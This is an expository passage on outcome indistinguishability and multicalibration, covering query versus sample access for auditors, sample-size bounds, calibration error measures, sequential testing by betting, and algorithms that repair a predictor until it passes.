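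All these bounds hold for any process behind the outcomes, but the larger ones are too large to guarantee a predictor that anyone could build. In Dwork and Tankala's example, the tolerance is 0.1 and the distinguishers can be as large as the hundredth power of the predictor's size. The guaranteed limit on the predictor's size is then about $n^{10^{300}}$ for descriptions of $n$ bits. A table listing the true probability for every possible description would also pass, and its $2^n$ entries would be fewer than that limit for any description that a computer could store.

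A much smaller predictor may also be enough in a particular case. For example, if the true probabilities are easy to compute, a predictor that outputs them passes with every kind of access.

### Why queries make the test harder

The bound for query access is large, and Dwork and colleagues show that much of it is unavoidable whatever the construction, assuming that a well-studied problem called clique counting is as hard as computer scientists believe.

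A clique in a network is a set of points that are all directly connected, such as people who all know one another. Computer scientists generally believe that counting the cliques of size $k$ among $n$ people takes at least about $n^{ck}$ steps, for some constant $c > 0$, so that each increase in $k$ multiplies the work.

However, counting cliques of size $k$ is much easier with access to the counts for cliques of size $k - 1$. Each clique of size $k - 1$ among a person's acquaintances becomes a clique of size $k$ when that person joins. Adding up these smaller cliques over all $n$ people counts every clique of size $k$ once for each member, or $k$ times, so dividing the sum by $k$ gives the answer. For example, if four people all know one another, each has three acquaintances, who form three pairs. The sum is 12, and dividing by 3 gives the four possible trios.

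Dwork and colleagues use this to design a forecasting problem. Each case consists of a network, a level from 1 to $m$, and a selection of binary digits from the clique count, where higher levels concern larger cliques. The outcome is 1 if an odd number of the selected digits are 1. This turns the count into a yes-or-no question, and several such questions recover the whole count. The outcomes involve no chance, so the true probabilities are all 0 or 1.

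There is one distinguisher for each level, and it answers 1 if the outcome it sees is correct:

1. At level 1, the distinguisher works out the correct outcome by itself. Real outcomes are always correct, so a predictor can pass only if its simulated outcomes are nearly always correct too.
2. At level 2, the distinguisher asks the predictor for the level-1 answers it needs, combines them as above and checks the outcome. The predictor has already had to get level 1 mostly right, so the check works, and the predictor now has to get level 2 mostly right as well.
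3. The same argument continues up to level $m$.

A predictor that passes against all $m$ distinguishers can therefore count the largest cliques, which takes about $n^{cm}$ steps. Each distinguisher takes only about $n^3$ steps, because it gets the results of the harder computations from the predictor.

This argument has a gap, because a predictor that is right about most networks could be wrong about exactly those that the distinguisher queries. The proof therefore uses a method by Oded Goldreich and Guy Rothblum, which replaces a query about one network with queries about randomly drawn ones. The predictor is usually right about those, so the distinguisher can keep errors from building up from level to level by repeating the procedure and taking the majority answer. If the predictor's rounded forecasts are right for 94% of the cases at one level, passing the next test guarantees 94% at the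 next level too.

The tolerance in this example is $1/(100m)$. The bound for sample access implies that some predictor, of size roughly a large constant times $n^3 m^2$, passes against all sample-access distinguishers that use no more computation than the ones here. If $m$ is large enough, that predictor is far too small to count the largest cliques, so it fails against a distinguisher that uses no more computation but can query the predictor.

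The lower bound shows that the predictor's running time must sometimes grow as $n$ to a power proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, while the construction's running time grows as $n$ to a power proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. Dwork and colleagues also prove a version under a milder assumption, roughly that some problems solvable with a modest amount of memory can't be solved in a feasible time, even by randomized algorithms. In that version, the outcomes are infeasible to compute, and the tolerance shrinks as the descriptions get longer.

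### From the theorem to real audits

Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors need query access "at the very least", not only a record of past predictions. They mention the risk-prediction tools that US courts often use. They argue that an auditor who can make queries may be able to run much stronger tests with the same computing power.

The theorem proves that past predictions aren't always enough, but it's a worst-case result. Tests that rely on a known formula, like the clique distinguishers, have no close equivalent in a hospital or a court. For example, nobody has a rule for calculating one patient's chance of survival exactly from the chances of a hundred others.

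Forecasts can still be related in weaker ways. Suppose a patient hasn't had a gene test, and 30% of such patients would test positive. The program forecasts 40% survival if the board enters a positive result and 80% if it enters a negative one. If the test is missing for reasons unrelated to the patient's health, the forecast without it should be $0.3 \times 40\% + 0.7 \times 80\% = 68\%$. If the program forecasts 75%, at least one of the three forecasts is wrong, and the board knows this before seeing any outcome. The board can then check whether untested patients like this one survive less often than the program predicts.

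The result about early queries also limits which audits the theorem supports. An auditor who runs a fixed set of invented profiles through a program before looking at the records is making all the queries in advance. In theory, this reduces the search but otherwise adds nothing to sample access. To get the full benefit, the auditor has to run variations of each real case.

Query access also matters less if the program is simple. If a court's risk tool just adds up points for age and previous arrests, an auditor can probably reconstruct the formula from past predictions and then query the reconstruction. This is much less realistic for a large neural network.

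Another problem with using the clique example to argue for stricter audits is that every computationally feasible predictor fails in it, even the best. An auditor would learn that the forecasts have a detectable error, but the developer might have no practical way to remove it. A regulator who required predictors to pass a test with query access could, in principle, be asking for something impossible.

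For ordinary risk tools, the postcode example seems a better reason to grant query access, because it doesn't rely on assumptions about hard computational problems. It requires only that the program's errors are related to how its predictions change when its inputs change, and that an auditor would struggle to work this out from the records.

### Outcomes that are categories or quantities

If the outcome is one of $k$ categories, such as recovery, relapse or death, the forecast needs $k - 1$ numbers to give a probability for each, since the probabilities sum to 1. The argument about groups carries over with little change, but each distinguisher now defines one group per category, containing the cases for which it answers 1 if that category occurs. If the average forecast for each category is within $\varepsilon/k$ of the truth in the corresponding group, the distinguisher's advantage is at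 most $\varepsilon$.

The problem is worse for calibration, because fewer cases share a forecast. If a forecaster rounds every probability to the nearest tenth and keeps the sum at 1, there are 11 possible forecasts for a yes-or-no outcome, 1,001 for five categories and 92,378 for ten. Checking each forecast separately soon becomes impractical.

When the outcome is a quantity, such as the number of years a patient survives, a forecast can give its whole distribution or only some statistics of it, such as the mean. *Beyond Bernoulli* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies both kinds of predictor. A mean alone isn't enough to simulate outcomes. An average of four years could mean that every patient survives four years, or that half survive one year and half survive seven. The distinguisher "survived more than five years" would never output 1 in the first case and would output 1 half the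 time in the second. A test of a predictor that gives only some statistics has to leave out questions that can't be answered from those statistics.

Even for the statistics that a predictor does give, the link with multicalibration is, in the paper's words, "more subtle than in the binary case". One difficulty arises with variance. Suppose a predictor correctly predicts that one patient will survive for exactly one year and another for exactly seven. The variance is zero for each patient, but the two outcomes together have a variance of 9. A test that compared the variance within a group to the average forecast variance would therefore reject a perfect predictor. Comparing only patients with the same forecast mean avoids this but makes the groups smaller. Farina and Perdomo show that a forecaster can also pass tests of variance and higher moments when the cases arrive one at a time.

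## Running the test on a finite record

An advantage is an average over a whole population, which nobody can observe. An auditor can only estimate it from a record of resolved cases, meaning those whose outcomes are known.

The record should contain no cases that the developers used to train the predictor. A predictor can memorize its training cases, giving 0.99 to every patient who survived and 0.01 to every patient who died. On those cases $y - p$ is close to zero, even if its forecasts for new patients are useless.

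### How many cases an audit needs

To test one distinguisher, the auditor averages $w(x)(y - p(x))$ over the $n$ cases in the record. Let $\hat{a}$ be this average and $a$ the distinguisher's true advantage, including its sign. Each term lies between −1 and 1. If the cases are independent, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$\Pr\big[\,|\hat{a} - a| > \varepsilon\,\big] \le 2e^{-n\varepsilon^2/2}.$$

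Now suppose the auditor tests $K$ distinguishers. The chance that at least one of the $K$ estimates is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $K$ times the right-hand side, a step known as the *union bound*. This stays below $\delta$ as long as

$$n \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2K}{\delta}.$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives these numbers of cases:

| Distinguishers chosen in advance | Cases for $\varepsilon = 0.05$ | Cases for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ |
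|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,950 | 73,800 |
| 1,000 | 8,480 | 212,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 14,000 | 350,000 |

Testing a thousand distinguishers takes less than three times as many cases as testing one, but making an estimate five times as precise takes 25 times as many. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), which introduced multicalibration, has a bound of the same form for groups chosen in advance.

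Suppose an auditor with 8,480 cases tests 1,000 distinguishers and the largest measured advantage is 0.02. The auditor can then be 95% confident that every true advantage is at most 0.07, which is too high to certify the predictor at a tolerance of 0.05. Certifying it would require estimates within 0.03 of the true advantages, which takes about 23,500 cases.

These numbers are conservative because Hoeffding's inequality covers the worst case. If the forecasts are near 50% and roughly right, about 385 cases are enough to estimate one advantage to within 0.05, according to the normal approximation.

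The inequality especially overstates the number of cases needed for small groups. To detect an average error of 0.1 in a group that makes up 2% of the population, the auditor needs a tolerance of 0.002, which requires 1.8 million cases according to the formula. Nearly all of those cases have a weight of zero because they are outside the group. If the auditor applies the inequality only to members of the group, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the test requires about 740 members, or about 37,000 cases in all.

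All of this assumes independent outcomes. The 2017 paper notes that its argument uses independence only to show that averages converge, so another guarantee of convergence would also work. Without such a guarantee, the number of cases can be misleading, because fifty questions about the same election may provide little more information than one.

### Rare events

Suppose a predictor puts the risk of a severe reaction to a drug at 1 in 10,000 for every patient, and the true rate is 1 in 1,000. The forecast is wrong by a factor of ten, but the distinguisher "it happened" has an advantage of only 0.0009, so an auditor with a tolerance of 0.01 would pass the predictor. A smaller tolerance would be hard to test using Hoeffding's inequality, which requires 7.4 million cases to estimate the advantage to within 0.001.

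Counting events directly is much more efficient. If the true rate is $r$, the chance of seeing no reaction in $n$ independent cases is $(1-r)^n$. For $r = 1/1{,}000$, that chance falls to 5% at about 3,000 cases. So an auditor who has seen 3,000 patients and no reactions can rule out, at the usual 5% level, a rate above 1 in 1,000. As a rule of thumb, the number of cases required is 3 divided by the rate.

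The same record gives very little support to the forecast of 1 in 10,000. Supporting that forecast in the same way would take 30,000 patients without a reaction. If the auditor sees exactly one reaction, they need about 4,740 patients to rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000. Even if the true rate is 1 in 10,000, a record of 3,000 patients has a 26% chance of including at least one reaction.

The counts apply to each group separately, so an auditor who wants to rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000 among pregnant patients needs 3,000 pregnant patients.

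### Searching for a distinguisher

An auditor often doesn't know where the errors are, and so can't write a good list in advance. The alternative is to train a second model on the first one's errors. For each case, the auditor computes $z = y - p(x)$. A patient with a forecast of 0.7 gets 0.3 after surviving and −0.7 after dying. The second model then looks for a rule $h(x)$, with values between −1 and 1, that makes the average of $h(x)z$ as large as possible. That average is exactly the advantage of a distinguisher with weight $h$. If anything in the descriptions predicts the errors, it can serve as a distinguisher. (One can also train a model to predict the predictor's loss on each case.)

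Computer scientists call this task *agnostic learning*. The learner has to do well compared with the best rule in some class, without assuming that any rule in the class fits the data exactly. If some rule in the class reaches an average of $\alpha$, a *weak* agnostic learner only has to return a rule that reaches some smaller positive value $\beta$, and that rule may come from outside the class.

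Conversely, finding distinguishers in a class is at least as hard as weak agnostic learning for that class. Suppose someone wants to learn a rule for cases labelled +1 or −1. They can use a predictor that assigns 0.5 to every case, and count a label of +1 as the event happening. Then $y - p$ is half the label, so a distinguisher with advantage $\beta$ is a rule whose average product with the labels is $2\beta$. The 2017 paper proves an equivalence of this kind for multicalibration, and *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) proves one for calibration tests of forecasts with many categories.

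Under standard assumptions, this makes the test hard to run for some classes that look simple. One example is the class of rules that compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold, for which agnostic learning is hard. The 2024 paper also considers people who use a forecast over $k$ categories to choose between two actions. The number of cases needed to audit forecasts for these users grows only polynomially with $k$, but under a standard assumption, no algorithm can carry out the audit in polynomial time.

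When a search finds a distinguisher that seems to have an advantage, the auditor has to check it on fresh cases. Suppose a predictor correctly assigns everyone a probability of 50%, and the auditor tries 1,000 worthless distinguishers on 500 cases, each distinguisher weighting the cases at random by 1 or −1. Each measured advantage has a standard error of 0.022, and the largest of the thousand will typically be about 0.075. On another 500 cases, the same distinguisher will usually show an advantage between −0.045 and 0.045. A model that searches through millions of rules can produce much larger advantages by chance.

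The auditor only has to test the selected rule on the fresh cases, so the first row of the table applies however many rules the search tried. If the search selects several rules, the auditor can use the formula with $K$ equal to the number selected.

Cases are no longer fresh once the auditor uses their results to choose another test on them. For example, if the result for women over 60 looks suspicious, the auditor might next test women over 60 who had surgery in winter. That choice depends on the data, so the union bound would have to count every distinguisher the auditor might have tried if earlier results had been different. The same problem arises in the 2017 paper, which repeatedly uses the same cases to find and correct errors. It avoids drawing a new sample each time by adding noise to the results, which limits how much any single case can influence the next step.

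### What an unsuccessful search shows

A distinguisher that still has an advantage on fresh data shows that the predictor fails, however the auditor found it. If the auditor finds no such distinguisher, the conclusion depends on how they searched. Testing a fixed list of distinguishers on enough cases gives an upper bound on the advantage of each one. A weak agnostic learner with a proven guarantee also gives a bound. If it finds nothing, then with high probability no rule in the class has an advantage of $\alpha$ or more.

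In practice, auditors are likely to use neural networks or collections of decision trees, which generally lack such guarantees. If one of these models finds no errors, there may be none to find, the record may be too short, or the model may be badly suited to the problem. A sensible check is to plant an error by lowering the forecasts by 0.1 for some group, then run the same search again and see whether it finds the group. If it doesn't, the original result is only weak evidence that the forecasts are free of errors.

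Even a search with a guarantee covers only its own class of rules and the features in the record. If the predictor is wrong about patients who live alone and the files don't mention living arrangements, a longer record won't reveal the error unless something else in the files is related to living alone.

### Measuring calibration error

Many audits report a single number for calibration, usually the expected calibration error. It is the largest advantage of any distinguisher that sees only the forecast and the outcome. It is hard to estimate well from a finite record because these distinguishers include every possible function of the forecast. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* that the estimate requires several cases with exactly the same forecast, and a neural network may never give the same forecast twice.

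Suppose a predictor's forecasts equal the true probabilities and are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with no repeats. Each forecast then has only one case, so the share of events among cases with that forecast is always 0 or 1. The expected calibration error computed from these shares is about 0.33, although the true value is zero.

The common remedy is to sort the forecasts into bins and compare averages within each bin. With 1,000 cases, the same perfect predictor would show an error of about 0.03 with 10 bins and about 0.10 with 100 bins, by chance. More data would shrink these errors, but it wouldn't stop expected calibration error from jumping when the forecasts barely change, as it did for forecaster 1. In an extreme example, the event never happens in the first half of the cases and always happens in the second half. Changing the forecasts from 0.5 for everyone to 0.499 for the first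 half and 0.501 for the second raises the expected calibration error from 0 to 0.499. Binning the new forecasts gives a measured error of 0 if the number of equal-width bins is odd, because both forecasts fall in the middle bin, and nearly 1/2 if the number is even, because a boundary at 0.5 separates them.

This also happens with real models. Błasiok and colleagues cite two studies in which changing the number of bins changed which of two models looked better calibrated. In *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test*, Henzi, Puke and colleagues (2022) examined a statistical test that is standard in medicine and compares the forecast and actual numbers of events in each bin. They applied it to forecasts of credit card default in Taiwan, with the bins chosen in 80 reasonable ways. For one set of forecasts, the p-values ranged from 0 to 0.91, so a researcher could have reached almost any conclusion by choosing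 the bins.

Smooth calibration error does better on both counts, because its weights can change no faster than the forecast. In the example with 0.499 and 0.501, the error is only about 0.0005. Gopalan and Hu prove that moving the forecasts by an average of $d$ changes the smooth calibration error by at most $2d$. The number of cases needed to estimate it depends on the precision required, not on how many different forecasts the predictor makes.

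Smooth calibration error can also be interpreted in terms of a predictor's *distance from calibration*, which Błasiok and colleagues define as the average amount by which its forecasts differ from those of the nearest perfectly calibrated predictor. In the example, this distance is at most 0.001, because changing both forecasts to 0.5 would make the predictor perfectly calibrated. Pairs of forecasts and outcomes don't determine the exact distance, because it depends on the cases themselves. But smooth calibration error is always within a factor of two of the smallest distance compatible with the pairs.

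The actual distance may be much larger. A smooth calibration error of 0.0001 guarantees only that the distance is below about 0.06. Even when the tester can see the cases, the exact distance is impractical to measure. According to *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026), computing it is NP-hard, meaning no efficient method is known or expected, and the number of cases needed to estimate it grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of distinct descriptions.

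A small smooth calibration error doesn't make forecasts safe to act on directly. Suppose the predictor in the example gives 0.501 in cases where the event never happens and 0.499 in cases where it always does. The smooth calibration error is still about 0.0005, but someone who bets on whichever outcome is more likely according to the forecast will lose every time. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated*, discuss adding a little random noise to each forecast before acting on it as a remedy. With noise of up to 0.022 in either direction, the person would lose about 52% of the bets, close to what they could expect if every forecast were 0.5.

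Another option is to use weights that are 1 on some interval of forecasts and 0 elsewhere. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting measure as efficient to estimate, and a small value limits how much a decision maker could gain by relabelling the forecasts without changing their order. The measure gives 0.25 for the reversed predictor, which seems right. But it also jumps from 0 to 0.25 when forecasts of 0.5 become 0.499 and 0.501 in the correct order. An auditor who cares about decisions may want that sensitivity, but the smooth version is better for a stable measurement.

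Błasiok and colleagues suggest that people who want to keep using bins shift all the boundaries together by a random amount, then add the average bin width to the resulting calibration error. The sum is an upper bound on the distance from calibration.

### Betting against the forecasts

The sample-size formula assumes that the auditor decides in advance how many cases to examine. But people who monitor a working predictor usually check the results as they come in. If they run an ordinary test at the 5% level ten times, at equal intervals, they have about a 19% chance of rejecting a perfect predictor at least once. If they keep testing indefinitely, they are practically certain to reject it eventually.

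Testing by betting avoids this. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against the forecasts, at the odds that the forecasts imply. Before each outcome, the gambler chooses a rival probability $q$. If the event happens, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by $q/p$, and if it doesn't, by $(1-q)/(1-p)$. If the forecast $p$ is right, the average multiplier is

$$p\cdot\frac{q}{p} + (1-p)\cdot\frac{1-q}{1-p} = 1,$$

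so nobody can expect to make money. Wealth can't go below zero, and the gambler never borrows.

Suppose a forecaster says 70% every time and the gambler thinks 50% is closer to the truth. The wealth is multiplied by 0.714 when the event happens and by 1.667 when it doesn't. An invented run of eleven cases might go like this:

| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
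| Did it happen? | no | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Wealth | 1.67 | 1.19 | 1.98 | 3.31 | 2.36 | 3.94 | 6.56 | 10.9 | 7.81 | 13.0 | 21.7 |

If the forecasts are right, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, a result called *Ville's inequality*. A gambler could plan to stop on reaching 20, and if that happened more than one time in 20, the average final wealth would exceed 1, which is impossible at fair odds. The auditor can therefore reject the forecasts at the 5% level after case 11, without having planned to stop there. The test would also have remained valid if the auditor had paused after case 8 and resumed a month later.

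This freedom makes the test less sensitive. The gambler's wealth of 21.7 corresponds to a p-value of 1/21.7, or 0.046, while an ordinary one-sided test planned in advance for exactly eleven cases would give 0.004 for the same outcomes.

Statisticians call this wealth an *e-value*, which is a quantity that is never negative and whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021) developed e-values for testing calibration and applied them to weather forecasts. *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (2021) used them to compare two forecasters.

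The bets are closely related to distinguishers. As Henzi and colleagues note, one can write the multiplier in terms of a stake $\lambda$. With the sign chosen to match the weights used here, it is

$$1 + \lambda\,(y - p), \qquad \lambda = \frac{q-p}{p(1-p)}.$$

The stake corresponds to the weight $w(x)$. If a distinguisher has a lasting advantage, the gambler can make money by betting on the event where the weight is positive and against it where the weight is negative. If forecasts of 50% should be 55%, a gambler who bets as if the probability were 55% can expect to reach 20 after roughly 600 cases.

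The gambler must choose each stake before seeing the outcome, but may use everything that happened earlier. Each case can therefore test the current bet and then help to improve the next one, so the auditor doesn't need a separate sample to confirm the result. The gambler can also divide the starting money equally among several strategies and add up their wealth. With 1,000 strategies, a single successful one has to multiply its share by 20,000 instead of 20. At a steady rate of growth, that takes a little over three times as long, so the time needed again rises with the logarithm of the number of strategies tried.

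A gambler's failure to get rich doesn't show that the forecasts are good. Suppose the forecast is 70% and the true chance is 75%. A gambler who bets as if the chance were 90% is right that the forecast is too low, but stakes too much and will go broke in the long run.

A gambler's chance of exposing bad forecasts also depends on what the gambler knows. In *Bet on Features*, Antonov, Pibernik and colleagues (2026) tested Chronos-2, a popular model for forecasting time series, on daily sales at 1,115 shops. The model might give, for example, a sales figure that a shop should have a 70% chance of staying at or below. Staying at or below that figure is a yes-or-no event with a forecast of 0.7, so the same bets apply. For probability levels near the middle of the range, gamblers who used no features rarely reached 20. Gamblers who knew whether the shop was running a promotion, or whether it was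 Saturday, reached it far more often. On simulated sales with correct forecasts, the rate of false alarms was close to the permitted 5%.

Antonov and colleagues also prove that if the forecasts are right on average given everything a gambler knows, no betting strategy can make that gambler's log wealth grow in expectation, even if a gambler who knows one more feature could win easily. Their gamblers learn how much weight to put on each feature, and the auditor can use the learned weights to identify what kind of error the model makes. Adding features didn't always help, because a gambler with only the most useful feature has less to learn.

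Betting can also show when a predictor went wrong. In *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026) tested forecasts for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. Each forecast gave a whole distribution for future inflation, and the gambler bet on where in that distribution the actual figure would fall. One family of models was systematically overconfident, and it failed especially clearly in the United States during the global financial crisis and in the euro area during the inflation surge after the pandemic. Tests on the full record often missed such episodes, because a model that forecasts too low for some years and too high for others can look fine overall.

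An auditor may only want to know whether a model's calibration has changed. The method in *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) raises an alarm if calibration shifts after deployment, but by design it does not flag a model that has been equally miscalibrated all along.

When monthly forecasts predict inflation twelve months ahead, the gambler has to place eleven more bets before learning the result of the first. Multiplying all the results together is no longer valid, because the errors of overlapping forecasts may be related. Grob and colleagues split the forecasts into twelve series, with a year between successive forecasts in each, and multiply only within a series. To allow stopping at any time, they average the highest wealth each series has reached so far and raise the threshold for that average, from 20 to about 135 for forecasts twelve months ahead.

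Vovk (2024), in *The diachronic Bayesian*, offers another way to test forecasters who revise their probabilities before the outcome is known. The gambler buys a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens, at a price equal to the current forecast, and can sell it at the new price after a revision. Suppose a forecaster gives one candidate after another a 60% chance in June and nearly always raises it to 70% in July. A gambler who buys in June and sells in July will make money, and the auditor will have evidence against the forecasts before anyone has voted.

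## Repairing a predictor until it passes

When a predictor fails an audit, the distinguisher that exposed it also shows how to improve it. If a weight function $w$ has a positive advantage, the forecasts are on balance too low where $w$ is positive and too high where it is negative. Moving them in the direction of $w$ should therefore help. Dwork and colleagues build an algorithm on this idea:

1. Start with any predictor $p$, such as one that says 50% for every case.
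2. Search the class for a weight function $w$ whose advantage, $\mathbb{E}[w(x)(y - p(x))]$, is above $\varepsilon$. If an advantage is below $-\varepsilon$, reverse the sign of $w$.
3. If there is no such $w$, stop. The predictor passes.
4. Otherwise, replace each forecast $p(x)$ with $p(x) + \varepsilon w(x)$.
5. Change any forecast above 1 to 1 and any forecast below 0 to 0, then return to step 2.

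If the distinguishers use the predictor's forecasts, queries or code, they work with the current version each time.

### Why the repairs must end

Each repair brings the predictor closer to the true probabilities, even though nobody knows what they are. Before any clipping in step 5, the inaccuracy falls by

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p - p^*)^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(p + \varepsilon w - p^*)^2\big] = 2\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\big[w(p^* - p)\big] - \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[w^2\big].$$

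The first average on the right is the advantage, which is above $\varepsilon$. The second is at most 1, because $w$ lies between −1 and 1. The inaccuracy therefore falls by more than $2\varepsilon^2 - \varepsilon^2 = \varepsilon^2$. Clipping never increases the inaccuracy, since a forecast of 1.04, for example, gets closer to any true probability when it becomes 1.

Inaccuracy starts at no more than 1 and can't go below 0, so there can be at most $1/\varepsilon^2$ repairs. If the first predictor assigns everyone a probability of 50%, its inaccuracy is at most 0.25, and the limit drops to $1/(4\varepsilon^2)$. With a tolerance of $\varepsilon = 0.05$, that is at most 100 repairs.

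The true probabilities enter the calculation only through the average of $w(p^* - p)$. This equals the average of $w(y - p)$, which can be estimated from outcomes. The same argument works with $y$ in place of $p^*$, so each repair also reduces the expected squared loss by more than $\varepsilon^2$. An auditor can check this reduction on a record of outcomes.

The repairs can also be larger than $\varepsilon$. If the advantage is $a$, moving the forecasts by $aw$ reduces the inaccuracy by at least $a^2$. (Dwork and colleagues move by half as much, which guarantees three quarters of that.)

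The weight function that is 1 on kind A and −1 on kind B has an advantage of 0.30 against forecaster 1 from the running example. One step of that size changes the forecasts from 50% for every case to 80% for kind A and 20% for kind B. These are forecaster 2's forecasts, and they match how often the event happens in each kind. The squared loss falls from 0.25 to 0.16, a drop of 0.09, or $0.30^2$.

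The repair is less direct if the class doesn't contain that weight function. Suppose it contains only the distinguishers "it happened" and "kind A and it happened", the tolerance is 0.05, and each step is as large as the advantage:

| Repair | Distinguisher that succeeds | Advantage | New forecast for A | New forecast for B | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 50% | 50% | 0.250 |
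| 1 | kind A and it happened | 0.150 | 65% | 50% | 0.216 |
| 2 | kind A and it happened | 0.075 | 72.5% | 50% | 0.208 |
| 3 | it happened | −0.113 | 61.3% | 38.8% | 0.195 |
| 4 | kind A and it happened | 0.094 | 70.6% | 38.8% | 0.182 |

Forecaster 1 had the right overall average at the start, but the first two repairs made it too high by raising only the forecasts for kind A. The third repair then moved kind A's forecast away from 80%. A repair can therefore make a predictor fail a test it used to pass, or make its forecasts for some group worse. The process still can't return to an earlier predictor, because every repair lowers the squared loss.

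### Where the repairs stop

After the fourth repair, both advantages are about 0.047 in size, so the predictor passes. It still overestimates the chance of the event for kind B by almost 19 percentage points. The error for kind A has the opposite sign and partly offsets this in the advantage of the distinguisher "it happened", and no distinguisher in the class tests kind B alone. With a smaller tolerance of 0.01, the average error for kind B could be at most 4 percentage points.

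A smaller tolerance doesn't help if none of the distinguishers can detect the error. If they use only the kind and the outcome, forecaster 2 passes at any tolerance, even if its inaccuracy is 0.16 and every true probability is 0 or 1. The algorithm stops when no distinguisher succeeds, whether or not $p$ has reached $p^*$. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that their method can learn "an *incorrect* model that cannot be detected by efficient inspection."

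*Multicalibration as Boosting for Regression* (2023) shows that stopping does mean the predictor is close to the truth when the class of rules used for testing satisfies a *weak learning condition*. Roughly, wherever the true probabilities would predict noticeably better than a single constant forecast, some rule in the class must also do noticeably better than a constant. A multicalibrated predictor is approximately as accurate as possible if this condition holds, but may not be otherwise. The condition depends on the true probabilities, so an auditor can't confirm it from a search that finds nothing.

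### Adding information and testers later

A long description of a person may still leave out what matters to the outcome. Dwork and colleagues note, for example, that a person's genome doesn't determine whether they will repay a loan. They propose collecting new data with richer descriptions, adding distinguishers that can use the new information, and resuming the repairs from the existing predictor.

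Suppose the existing predictor is forecaster 2, and someone adds a test result to every description. Of the 500 A cases, the 400 in which the event happened test positive and the other 100 test negative. The weight function that is 1 on positive A cases and −1 on negative ones has an advantage of 0.16. A step of that size raises the forecast for the positive cases from 80% to 96% and lowers it for the negative ones to 64%. With a tolerance of 0.05, the algorithm makes three more repairs and stops with forecasts of 100% for the positive cases and about 45% for the negative ones.

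The 45% forecast is poor for cases where the event never happens, but they make up only a tenth of the population, so the remaining advantage is below 0.05. Progress was also slow because the advantage is smaller for smaller groups. Dividing the step by the average of $w^2$ corrects for this. With that correction, a repair aimed only at the cases where the event never happens would have taken their forecast to zero in one step.

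Adding information to the descriptions can change $p^*$, but it doesn't reset the limit on repairs, because the argument about squared loss doesn't depend on $p^*$. Forecaster 2 has a squared loss of 0.16, and every repair at a tolerance of 0.05 lowers it by more than 0.0025, so fewer than 64 repairs remain, whatever information people add later. This assumes that the cases and outcomes keep coming from the same population. If a new treatment changes survival rates, the loss can rise again and more repairs may be necessary.

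New tests can also come from outsiders. *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (2022) proposes letting anyone submit a group and a rule that predicts better for it. If the improvement is real and large enough, the developer uses the new rule for the group's members. The developer can accept at most $2/\varepsilon$ groups, where $\varepsilon$ is roughly the smallest improvement in overall loss that counts.

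Since groups overlap, a patch for one group can undo an earlier gain for another. Repeating the earlier patch might not be enough, because the model may have improved further for that group in the meantime. In the paper's solution, the developer keeps every past version of the model. After each accepted patch, the developer checks whether any past version did better on any group already in the model and, if so, reverts to it for that group. The developer can make these comparisons only on a sample. *Diversified Ensembling* (2024), which describes an experiment with this kind of crowdsourcing, points out that nobody can verify an improvement on the true distribution.

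### How much data learning takes

Each repair depends on the results of earlier ones, so the simplest way to keep the cases fresh is to draw a new sample for every repair. Testing $K$ distinguishers takes on the order of $\log K/\varepsilon^2$ cases, and there may be about $1/\varepsilon^2$ repairs, so Dwork and colleagues get a total of about $\log K/\varepsilon^4$. With 1,000 distinguishers and a tolerance of 0.05, that is on the order of a million cases, compared with 8,480 for auditing a finished predictor to the same precision.

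Noarov and Roth (2026) closed this gap in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*. For any finite list of $K$ distinguishers whose inputs are the case, the forecast and the outcome, they can learn a passing predictor from about $\log K/\varepsilon^2$ cases. Apart from logarithmic factors, this is no more data than is needed to check a predictor.

The method processes cases one at a time, making a forecast for each before using its outcome to improve the forecasting rule. It then combines the rules from all rounds by choosing among them at random. Earlier researchers used the same approach, but their predictors still made random choices with each forecast, so two identical patients could get different probabilities.

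Fixing the random choices in advance doesn't always work. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of case. The event never happens in the first kind and always happens in the second. A randomized predictor gives the first kind a forecast of 1/3 two thirds of the time and 2/3 the rest of the time, and does the reverse for the second kind. This predictor is perfectly calibrated. But if its random choices are fixed so that all cases of the same kind get the same forecast, either 1/3 or 2/3, the expected calibration error is at least 1/6. Noarov and Roth avoid this problem by first estimating a range for the true probability of each description. Descriptions that recur often get narrow ranges, so their forecasts can't vary much. Rare descriptions get wide ranges, but fixing their random choices does little harm because the resulting errors tend to cancel.

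For infinite classes, when distinguishers don't see the forecasts, *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* replaces $\log K$ with the *fat-shattering dimension*. Roughly, this dimension is the largest number of cases on which the class can realize every pattern of high and low weights. The paper also emphasizes that passing can take much less data than learning $p^*$ closely. For example, if every distinguisher ignores half of the cases, the learner needs no data about that half.

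Multicalibration needs more data because it involves more distinguishers. Suppose the forecasts are rounded to about $1/\varepsilon$ values. Measuring a group's expected calibration error takes one distinguisher for each way of assigning a weight of 1 or −1 to every value, which gives $2^{1/\varepsilon}$ distinguishers per group. The logarithm of that number is proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, so $\log K/\varepsilon^2$ becomes about $1/\varepsilon^3$.

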